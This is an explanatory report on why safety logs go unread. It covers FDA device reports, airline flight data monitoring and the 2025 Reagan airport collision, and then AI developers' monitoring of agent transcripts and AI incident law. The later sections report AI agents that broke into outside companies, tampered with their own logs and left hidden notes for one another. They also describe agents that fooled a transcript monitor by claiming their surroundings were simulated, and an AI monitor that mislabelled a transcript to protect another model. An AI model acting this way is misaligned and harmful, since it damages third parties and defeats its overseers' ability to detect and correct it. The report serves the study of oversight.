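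The FDA made such searches easier in March 2026, when it launched a single system to replace its seven databases. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says users should be able to sort and graph device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE offered about ten years of reports and no graphs. The agency also promised to publish reports in real time. It planned to move device reports to the new system by the end of May, and the trade site MedDeviceGuide says it did. But in July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database updated monthly, so the change may have been less complete than MedDeviceGuide suggests.

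The new system did not change what companies must report or when. Morgan Lewis advises them to watch how their products appear in it, because patients' groups and plaintiffs' lawyers will be able to do the same. That gives manufacturers an incentive to read their own reports, though it may also encourage vaguer descriptions. Publishing a report the day it arrives makes little difference if the manufacturer sent it six months late, and graphs cannot make up for a missing description.

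Mandatory reporting can also make companies read their own records, an effect that is easy to miss in the database. Becton Dickinson went through 2 million service records because it had a legal duty to report what they contained and an inspector had visited. Those records were much closer to a log than anything the FDA would normally receive. Without the duty, the inspector would have had little basis for objecting that they had gone unread. This internal reading, done before a company sends a report, may be some of the most valuable that a reporting rule produces. It depends on inspectors looking for events that a company failed to report, which they can find only by examining the company's own files.

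Checking files after complaints arrive still misses problems nobody complained about. An editorial published with Everhart and colleagues' study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), argues that MAUDE can supplement active surveillance, in which researchers search data from routine medical care. These data include patients whose devices worked, so researchers can calculate how often devices fail. They can also find injuries that no doctor or manufacturer linked to the device. Active surveillance requires records that identify each patient's device and someone to search them regularly, not just after complaints.

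## Where are logs read routinely, and what makes that work?

Many airlines regularly search the logs of ordinary flights, including flights nobody has complained about. Most of the world calls this flight data monitoring, while Americans call it flight operational quality assurance (FOQA).

Routine reading of flight data grew out of accident investigation. The US government required flight recorders in 1958, and airlines later added quick access recorders, which make flight data easy to download. Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester (2012), in *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs*, cite government auditors who found that the data also helps airlines save fuel and avoid unnecessary engine maintenance. Some of the benefit therefore comes from logs that contain no incident, and the earlier cost model left that benefit out.

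The programmes are voluntary in the United States. In 2010, airlines with a programme operated most scheduled US flights, but only 17% of smaller airlines had one.

### From an ordinary landing to a changed procedure

An airliner usually approaches the runway at an angle of three degrees, which at a ground speed of 140 knots means descending about 740 feet a minute. Airlines typically require an aircraft below 1,000 feet to be close to its landing speed, have its wheels down and flaps set, and descend at no more than about 1,000 feet a minute. Otherwise the approach is unstable and the crew should abandon it, because landing anyway raises the risk of hitting the runway too hard or running off the end.

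Suppose a crew is still descending at 1,400 feet a minute when it reaches 800 feet. At that rate the aircraft would hit the ground in 34 seconds instead of 65. The crew slows the descent and lands normally. The passengers may not notice this near miss and the crew may not report it, but flight data monitoring can find it:

1. After the flight, the airline copies the recorder's data, over a wireless link or from a memory card.
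2. Software compares the flight with set limits and flags the descent rate. The small operator that Lowe and colleagues studied monitored about 53 kinds of event.
3. An analyst checks the flag and discards it if, for example, a sensor was faulty or the airport has an unusually steep approach.
4. The airline removes the crew's names early on. If the data does not explain the event, a gatekeeper, whom both the pilots and the airline trust, can identify the crew for a limited time and ask what happened. The crew might reply that air traffic control kept them too high for too long.
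5. Analysts look for a pattern. AVweb's *FOQA* imagines that one flight in five descends too fast on a particular approach. The procedure itself then probably needs redesigning. If the events happen everywhere, the airline may change its training instead.

The airline's routine supplies the reason to look that Anthropic lacked.

### Why pilots accept it

In the 1980s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, installed software that alerted managers when aircraft had come too close together. Managers routinely used it to discipline controllers, who called it the "snitch patch".

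Pilots wanted protection from the same treatment. The FAA, airlines and pilots' unions spent about ten years on talks and rule-making to develop the legal protections, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. A 2001 rule, as summarised by the US transport department (DOT), bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, airlines must send the FAA aggregate data. The rule does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots, so unions negotiate that protection separately.

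Lawsuits remain a risk. After a 1994 crash near Charlotte, a federal court refused to protect safety data that an airline had collected voluntarily, but after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, another court let the airline involved keep such data private. Lowe and colleagues report that airlines with monitoring programmes have judged it more defensible to know about a danger and act than to avoid knowing.

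Formal protections do not fully reassure people. Lowe and colleagues surveyed 83 government pilots about four years after their programme began. About 45% worried that the FAA would use the data for enforcement, which the rule forbids, and 46% worried about discipline, although their programme's agreement strongly protected them from it. Yet most also thought the programme would make flying safer. The survey was anonymous, so a pilot could have answered twice, but it suggests that an operator can run such a programme without first gaining every employee's trust.

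### The institutions around the airline

A recorder shows that an aircraft descended too fast but often not why, so aviation also collects accounts from the people involved. NASA, the US space agency, has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA pays for it but does not learn who filed a report unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation if it finds out from another source. NASA's specialists read the reports, warn the industry about urgent hazards, and publish the rest without names.

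Airlines have their own reporting programmes, in which a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report. The airline cannot use an accepted report to discipline a pilot. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, drugs or lies.

A single airline may see a problem too rarely to recognise it. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) therefore pools data from more than 250 organisations, including 45 airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details and analyses the data. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS can draw on recorder data from over 32 million flights and radar data from over 120 million.

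The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is independent of the FAA and can publicly blame it, but it can only recommend changes. It may request ASIAS data only about specific airline accidents, and the programme's board must approve both the request and anything the NTSB publishes from the data. These terms help persuade airlines to share their data, but they also prevent the NTSB from searching it for signs of future accidents.

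### Does monitoring make flying safer?

The study by Lowe and colleagues offers some direct evidence from 5,194 flights by a small fleet of FAA Learjets over 53 months from July 2006. Each quarter, the pilots received notes that named nobody and explained which risky events had become more common, why they were dangerous and how to avoid them.

The researchers examined two common events: descending too fast between 1,200 and 400 feet, and flying too fast below 10,000 feet. They used an interrupted time series, which accounts for existing trends in the monthly rates and tests whether a lasting change followed each note. The notes discussed one event 11 times and the other 9 times, giving 20 tests. The rate fell significantly in seven of them, though only barely in one, and never rose significantly. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests.

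That is fairly good evidence that feedback helped, but there was no comparison group. The notes also tended to follow quarters in which an event had become more common, and an unusually bad quarter is often followed by a better one anyway. The first note went out only two months after the data began, so there is little record of how the pilots flew without feedback, and none of how they flew before monitoring. The researchers kept the monthly rates confidential, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also worked for the FAA, which promotes these programmes.

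The study is even weaker evidence about accidents, which are far too rare to count in 5,194 flights. Airline accidents have become much less common in the decades since monitoring spread, but over the same period aircraft gained better ground-collision warnings and crews trained in better simulators. Comparing airlines that monitor with those that don't would mostly compare large airlines with small ones. Monitoring with feedback probably reduces the lapses it measures, and fewer unstable approaches should mean fewer accidents, but we don't know how much it contributed to the fall in accidents.

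### What the data showed about Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4 along the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's 200-foot limit would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to that runway. Controllers relied heavily on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets.

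The hazard was already in the data, as the NTSB's final report sets out:

| Source | What it contained about aircraft near the airport | What happened to it before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data available to ASIAS | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | Nobody actively monitored it |
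| An FAA system that reconstructs flight paths | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA used the system mainly to study efficiency |
| An FAA system that flags risky encounters | 874 flags, June 2022 to May 2025 | Reviewers classed none as a near midair collision |
| Airlines' flight data | 78 automatic commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | ASIAS identified some risk, but farther from the runway |
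| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | Reviewers did not identify a raised risk of collision |
| Army near-miss reports | None | There was nothing to review |

The figure of 15,214 needs some care. These encounters represent 1.6% of airline flights at the airport, and aircraft may legally pass that close if a pilot is watching the other aircraft. The radar data doesn't show whether one was. A better measure of danger is the 85 encounters in which the aircraft were within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, about two a month. (The 85 pilot reports are a separate count.)

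Spotting a pattern is also easier after a crash, when investigators know which airport to examine. But the controllers at Reagan had found the spot before the crash. After a near miss there in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4.

### Why nobody acted

The measure ASIAS used made Reagan look safe. Airliners have a system that commands the pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent, and analysts counted these commands as a sign of danger. But the system withholds them below 900 feet during descent, to avoid false alarms near airports, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. Reagan had 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th among 257 airports, so an analyst who used the ranking to decide where to look would have started with other airports.

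In testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) explains that the FAA's reviewers judged flagged encounters subjectively and largely by whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers who check for compliance will keep approving a dangerous arrangement if the rules allow it. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, which made it hard to compare airports or track trends.

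The controllers' proposal to move Route 4 failed, and members of the group recalled senior managers giving little explanation. The group also suggested marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. All three meanings of "unread" therefore apply: nobody was watching the radar data, reviewers misjudged the flags, and the controllers' finding did not lead to changes.

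The Army had even less information. It used its Black Hawks' flight data only for maintenance, although Defense Department policy required it to monitor flights for safety. An Army official said the department had declined to pay for this. After the collision, the FAA analysed radar data and found that about half of the helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 (260 of 523) had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. They told investigators they felt free to raise concerns, so fear was probably not the main reason. At the FAA, by contrast, one safety specialist would not talk to investigators until after retiring.

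Ordinary flight data monitoring was not enough here either. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had a monitoring programme and took part in ASIAS, but did not identify the risk. Such monitoring works best when one crew departs from its own airline's limits. At Reagan, the danger came from how two organisations' aircraft interacted, and neither organisation's logs showed all of it. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had triggered an airliner's collision-avoidance system, and one changed its procedures once it found out.

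### The FAA's response

In March 2025 the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts. A year later, after two further incidents, it stopped relying on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by sight at major airports. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had not lacked data and that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action" (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision*). The agency is also creating a Safety Integration Office and a single safety-management system for all its branches.

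The outside assessments are mixed. *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2026) reports that Bedford said the FAA was making progress on 19 of 35 NTSB recommendations. In September the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026). That label can mean that the agency disagreed, proposed an inadequate alternative or acted too slowly. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) describes a National Academies committee's November finding that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes had worked.

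Two of the NTSB's recommendations deal directly with unread data. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close encounter while the records still exist. The House passed an aviation safety bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, and its published text has sections on both subjects (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the final legislation in mid-November.

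### What hospitals, carmakers and AI developers could copy

Airlines can set useful limits because physics makes some flying clearly abnormal. Infusion pumps are the closest equivalent, since their drug libraries already contain dose limits. A hospital could check each month which limits nurses override most often. If half the nurses on a ward override the same limit, it may be wrong, just as a badly designed approach can make many crews descend too fast. Pump logs would still need a common format before hospitals could easily pool them, and there are thousands of hospitals, compared with 45 airlines in ASIAS.

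The car industry has few large manufacturers, which should make pooling easier. Connected cars can also send manufacturers data from ordinary driving, such as Tesla's record of inattentive drivers. Event data recorders can't support routine monitoring because they save data only around a crash.

An AI agent has no equivalent of a safe descent rate, because the same command can be harmless in one task and a break-in in another. Developers can still flag some actions in every task, such as any connection from a sandbox to the internet or any use of a password that the task did not supply. This would have caught several of the 2026 incidents, but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police. When an agent breaks into another company's system, each side has only part of the record, which was also the difficulty at Reagan.

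Aviation's incentives are harder to copy. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and pilots risk their own lives. An overdose at one hospital drives few patients away from hospitals in other cities. AI developers may share some reputational risk, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts, but a developer might also win customers from a rival that has had an incident.

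Pilots' unions were strong enough to insist on protection before the monitoring began. Nurses would need similar guarantees before a hospital reviewed their pump entries, because the legal protection for hospital analysis does not by itself stop a manager from disciplining them. A developer does not need a gatekeeper to hide which model was involved, since an AI agent has no licence to lose. But the people who set up the test or dismissed an alert could lose their jobs, and they may know things that the transcript does not contain.

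Feedback may be the hardest part for AI developers to copy. A pilot who learns that colleagues have been descending too fast can descend more slowly. A developer mostly corrects a model by training it, and if the training penalises flagged transcripts, the model may learn to avoid the flags rather than the behaviour. Pilots could also try to game the limits, but they have little opportunity to alter the recording, whereas some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs.

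## Can software read the logs that people cannot?

An airline's software can flag a landing approach by comparing a few numbers with set limits, but judging an agent's transcript requires working out what the agent had permission to do. Until recently, only a person could do that. AI models can now make many of these judgments, and can read far more transcripts than any team of people.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

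Anthropic used a different method for each of its two searches in the summer of 2026. In July it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it had an AI agent search the 141,006 runs. An agent doing this usually decides which transcripts to open, which is fast but doesn't guarantee that it checks every relevant one. This search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

In the wider search, software first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses or public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). This kind of scan doesn't require understanding the text. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

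Even after the filter, Claude had 65 times as many transcripts to review as the July search had covered. A person would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 900 working years, to review them at ten minutes each.

A filter also limits what the second stage can find. If a transcript contained no sign of the internet, the filter did not pass it to Claude, whatever else the agent had done. Some of OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on an internal server, and a filter like this might have discarded their transcripts unless the agents had also tried to get online.

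The September result also depends on the severity threshold. It covered only incidents about as bad as the four break-ins, so it isn't contradicted by the several milder kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic reported in October. For example, Claude had used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

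The search found all four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it worked. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still catch all four about 24% of the time, and one that caught half would do so about 6% of the time. The four also had a lot in common, since all happened in evaluations built by one partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

### Why most alarms are false

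A monitor's recall is the share of real incidents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless logs it flags. A monitor can do well on both measures and still produce mostly false alarms, because harmless logs far outnumber incidents.

Suppose an operator has a million logs and one in 10,000 contains an incident, the same invented rate as in the earlier reading example. That makes 100 logs with incidents and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the incidents. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless logs, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged logs contains an incident.

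| Invented monitor | Incidents flagged | Harmless logs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Two monitors in a row, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Perfect recall barely changes the share of flags that are real, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises that share about ninefold. Adding a second monitor to check the first one's flags raises it even more, although it misses another nine incidents. The last row assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both are AI models that are misled by the same excuse, the second will miss many of the same incidents and pass many of the same false alarms.

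A monitor can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms. At ten minutes a log, reading all 10,089 flags from the first monitor would take about 1,700 hours and could uncover 90 incidents. The same amount of reading without the monitor would uncover about one.

Real incidents may be much rarer than this. Anthropic's wider search found seven harmful runs in 481 million. Across that many runs, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 4.8 million false alarms, too many for people to read, so an AI model would have to do most of the sorting.

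People also have to stay alert while reading the flags. Fewer than 1% of the first monitor's flags would be real incidents, making them rarer than most of the targets that people often missed in the visual-search experiments described earlier. If the monitor caught 90 out of 100 incidents and a reviewer wrongly dismissed 30% of those, the operator would learn of only 63.

### Replaying the incidents

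Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Some were classifiers that block cyberattacks in its public products. Another, used in the "auto mode" of its coding tool Claude Code, checks each action Claude proposes and blocks dangerous ones. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, using Claude Opus 4.8 for the first reading.

| Monitor | Mythos 5, which published a malicious package | Opus 4.7, which attacked a company with its target's name | Internal model, which broke into an unrelated company |
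|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers' results look best, but their task was easy. Given the whole transcript, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would flag a legitimate test for the same reason. Anthropic doesn't use them or the auto-mode classifier in cybersecurity evaluations because both flag too much.

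Auto mode did poorly on the internal model's run, perhaps because the run looked so much like an ordinary hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the classifier not to block the intended activities of such exercises. That instruction reduces false alarms but may also have reduced recall here.

The most worrying result is that the offline monitor flagged only 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and classified the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

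Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would have made the internal model's incident harder to catch. The offline monitor flagged none of that run's tool calls or results, and it probably caught the incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raised a flag. This would cost about twice as much and could nearly double the false alarms.

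Written reasoning could also become less informative. Anthropic found this spring that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. A model that learns to write for a reviewer may also learn to write reasoning that reassures one. In February, Anthropic had undone three days of training after a model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

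OpenAI is more optimistic about its own monitoring. It estimates that its current system would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tried the automatic reviewer from its coding tool on some of the runs involved, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

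Both companies ran these tests knowing which transcripts contained the incidents, and some of the monitors were new. Anthropic reports that its live monitors for sandbox escapes catch the behaviour reliably, but it built them in response to the incidents, so they were almost certain to pass. The offline monitor's miss is stronger evidence because it happened despite this hindsight.

Replaying only the incidents also can't measure false alarms. Even a monitor that paged somebody every hour would have paged somebody before the break-in. A better test would mix incidents the monitor's builders didn't know about with several weeks of ordinary transcripts, and count the unnecessary pages.

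OpenAI's estimate covers only when the page would have gone out, not what staff would have done next. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised a correct alert, and the responders let the evaluation continue.

### Alarms that people dismiss

Reviewers of Anthropic's training environments dismissed some correct flags as false positives, even though real problems were not rare. In the spring of 2026 the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. If 10% had real faults, the first monitor in the invented example would have been right about 91% of the time.

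Workload is a more likely explanation, since problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them. Dismissing a flag also takes less effort than repairing an environment, though Anthropic has not accused its reviewers of choosing the easier option. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissal and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise.

Some of these rulings are hard even with plenty of time. As OpenAI points out, developers often want an agent to find a clever shortcut, so it isn't obvious which shortcuts are efficient and which are cheating. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same transcript, and a monitor can't be more accurate than the definition of cheating its builders gave it.

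OpenAI's monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they know in advance what to do if they are unsure.

The rule will sometimes interrupt a harmless experiment, which is acceptable if severe alerts are fairly uncommon. If they come several times a night, responders will feel pressure to find reasons to call them false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

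A pause half an hour after an alert can still come too late. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 credentials stolen from Hugging Face were on the agents' message board. Even if the upload had triggered an alert immediately, the pause might have come after the theft.

Blocking an action before it runs avoids that delay. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends the whole run, which matters when a run lasts ten hours or more. Auto mode refuses only the single action and lets the agent try something else. Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, but in Anthropic's limited tests, auto mode generally blocked those attempts too.

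### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face used AI to detect an intruder and to work out what the intruder had done. Its security software collects small signs of trouble from many systems, and a language model helps separate the important ones from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system flagged the break-in by connecting several signs, none of which revealed it alone.

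The company then had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that reconstructing these by hand was impractical, partly because thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Even at one minute per action, a person would have needed almost 300 hours. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 7,677 reconstructed actions on July 11, the busiest day, which is an average of one every 11 seconds.

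AI agents read the whole log, put the events in order, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. In a later technical timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), the company warned that attacks by AI agents greatly increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", so other victims may soon need similar help.

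Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on the company's own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company.

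Any organisation that plans to use AI to read its security logs could face the same obstacle. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model before an incident. It does not argue against the filters, which are meant to stop people from using the models for attacks like this one.

The reconstruction of the attack left some questions unanswered. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell scattered test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The AI model behind the attack also could not be identified from the log.

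Reconstructing an attack is also easier in some respects than searching for one. Every event in Hugging Face's log came from the attacker, so there was no harmless activity to cause the base-rate problem. The speed of the reconstruction is therefore little evidence of how well the same model would find seven bad runs among 481 million.

### How far to trust an AI reader

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the same attack, had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from OpenAI and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They therefore had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

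The investigators report that their classifier, which sorted the agents' messages by purpose, was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring software from attempts to tamper with logs. They combined the two categories, which made the results less detailed but probably more accurate. If they had not checked the classifier's work, they might have published two precise but misleading figures.

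AI can search 70,000 messages for a word almost instantly, but someone still has to find out what the word means. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

Careful reading also costs much more than scanning. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running AI models, or about $300 per transcript, although some of that paid for experiments and the messages. At that price, the second stage of Anthropic's wider search would have cost about $2.8 billion. A developer can afford to read this carefully only the few transcripts that cheaper methods have picked out.

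Research organisations have begun to offer general tools for reading logs. Docent, from the non-profit lab Transluce, lets researchers search transcripts for behaviour they describe in ordinary language. Inspect Scout is similar and works with testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Petri, a public version of the system Anthropic uses to audit its own models, puts a model through simulated situations and grades its behaviour, so it tests models more than it reads existing logs.

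The accuracy of such a tool depends on what the user asks it to find, so no single figure can describe it. It may find every transcript in which an agent used a password but miss many in which an agent deceived someone. The replays of Anthropic's monitors are among the more informative measurements available, and in them a single monitor flagged anywhere from about 1% to about 50% of an attack's actions.

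People can identify a tool's false alarms by reviewing the logs it flags, but this doesn't show which incidents it missed. Anthropic used a model to score transcripts for biased reasoning and reported that the scores seemed well calibrated when people reviewed individual cases. To measure recall, people must also search the logs that the tool did not flag. If incidents occur once in 10,000 logs and the tool catches 90% of them, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged logs to find one missed incident.

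An operator can check a monitor with less work by planting known incidents among the real logs. If the operator plants 100 and the monitor finds 90, the monitor probably catches between about 83% and 95% of incidents of that kind. But the planted incidents will resemble failures that somebody has already imagined. Anthropic's worst incident occurred in a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, a situation the company's tests before release had never included.

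Very low rates are hard to interpret because false positives could account for them. A classifier estimated that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were not real. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless episode in 4,000 could produce that figure with no real cases. Changes in the rate over time can still be informative if the classifier's error rate stays roughly constant. OpenAI used AI-assisted monitoring to track such changes, and its review found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common during one training run while the more serious kind rose sharply.

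An AI monitor might even misreport on purpose. In one of Anthropic's case studies of agents that acted against their instructions, an agent mislabelled a transcript, and the motives described include protecting another model. This doesn't show that monitors do so routinely, but it is a reason to have people, or a model from a different developer, read a random sample of the transcripts that a monitor has marked as harmless.

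### Logs the agent cannot alter

All of this reading assumes that the log is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so operators need to keep logs in storage that the agents cannot alter. OpenAI, however, stated that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different records.

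Secure storage guarantees only that nobody has changed an entry since the system saved it. To check whether the entry was true when it was saved, an investigator needs a second record from a separate system, such as the network equipment that handled the agent's connections. If the transcript shows no contact with the internet and the network log shows thousands of connections, at least one of the two records is wrong. OpenAI is adding sensors to its host machines and monitoring for network connections, which could provide such records.

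Victims have a similar problem with their own logs, even when nobody has altered them. SANS warns that an autonomous attacker leaves behind "evidence it partly invented", which most incident response plans do not account for. Hugging Face's reconstruction had to allow for decoys, and a model could take the attacker's text at face value, as the monitor did with Mythos 5's.

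## What should be required of those who run AI agents?

In late 2026 an AI developer could obey the main AI laws in Europe and the United States and still take months to discover that its agent had broken into someone else's system. The laws mostly require developers to report serious failures, and in Europe some operators will also have to keep logs. None clearly requires anyone to read agents' transcripts before something goes wrong.

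### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months, compared with Anthropic's default of 30 days in 2025. Article 72 also requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Of all the rules in these laws, this comes closest to requiring someone to read the logs, although the data need not be logs. Article 73 gives suppliers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 for the most disruptive cases.

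An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires a report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025, when the code was still a draft, that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

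US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | What it requires | Must anyone read a log? | When the reporting clock starts |
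|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging (from December 2027 or August 2028) | High-risk systems record events, and suppliers and users keep the logs for at least six months | No | No reporting duty |
| EU AI Act, monitoring and incidents (in practice, from the same dates) | Suppliers analyse performance data and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Partly, since the data they analyse need not be logs | Awareness |
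| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days and analyse the cause | In practice yes, but only after an incident | Awareness that the model was involved |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Discovery |
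| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Only if the developer's own framework promises it | Awareness |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Large developers pay for an annual outside audit | Not expressly, though an auditor could ask to see some | The audit has no such clock |

Every reporting deadline in the table runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, but most of the delay can come before then, as it did in the 2026 cases.

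American health-privacy law has a better trigger. A hospital must tell patients about a data breach within 60 days of discovering it, and the law treats the breach as discovered on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Suppose an AI law adopted this test, and regulators decided that a careful developer scans its test runs within 30 days. A break-in on April 15 would then count as discovered by May 15, even if nobody had looked. But courts would need an accepted standard of diligence, and AI developers don't yet have one.

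### Incidents that fall outside the laws

A better trigger would not help with incidents that the laws don't cover. SB 53 was already in force during the 2026 break-ins, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents, some of which tried to disguise their cheating, might meet that test, but the intrusion into the Medicare portal and the false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly would not.

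The EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, which is when most of these incidents happened. The code of practice comes closer to covering them, because it lists cyberattacks among the incidents that signatories must report. But Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, and it is unclear how far the code applies to such a model.

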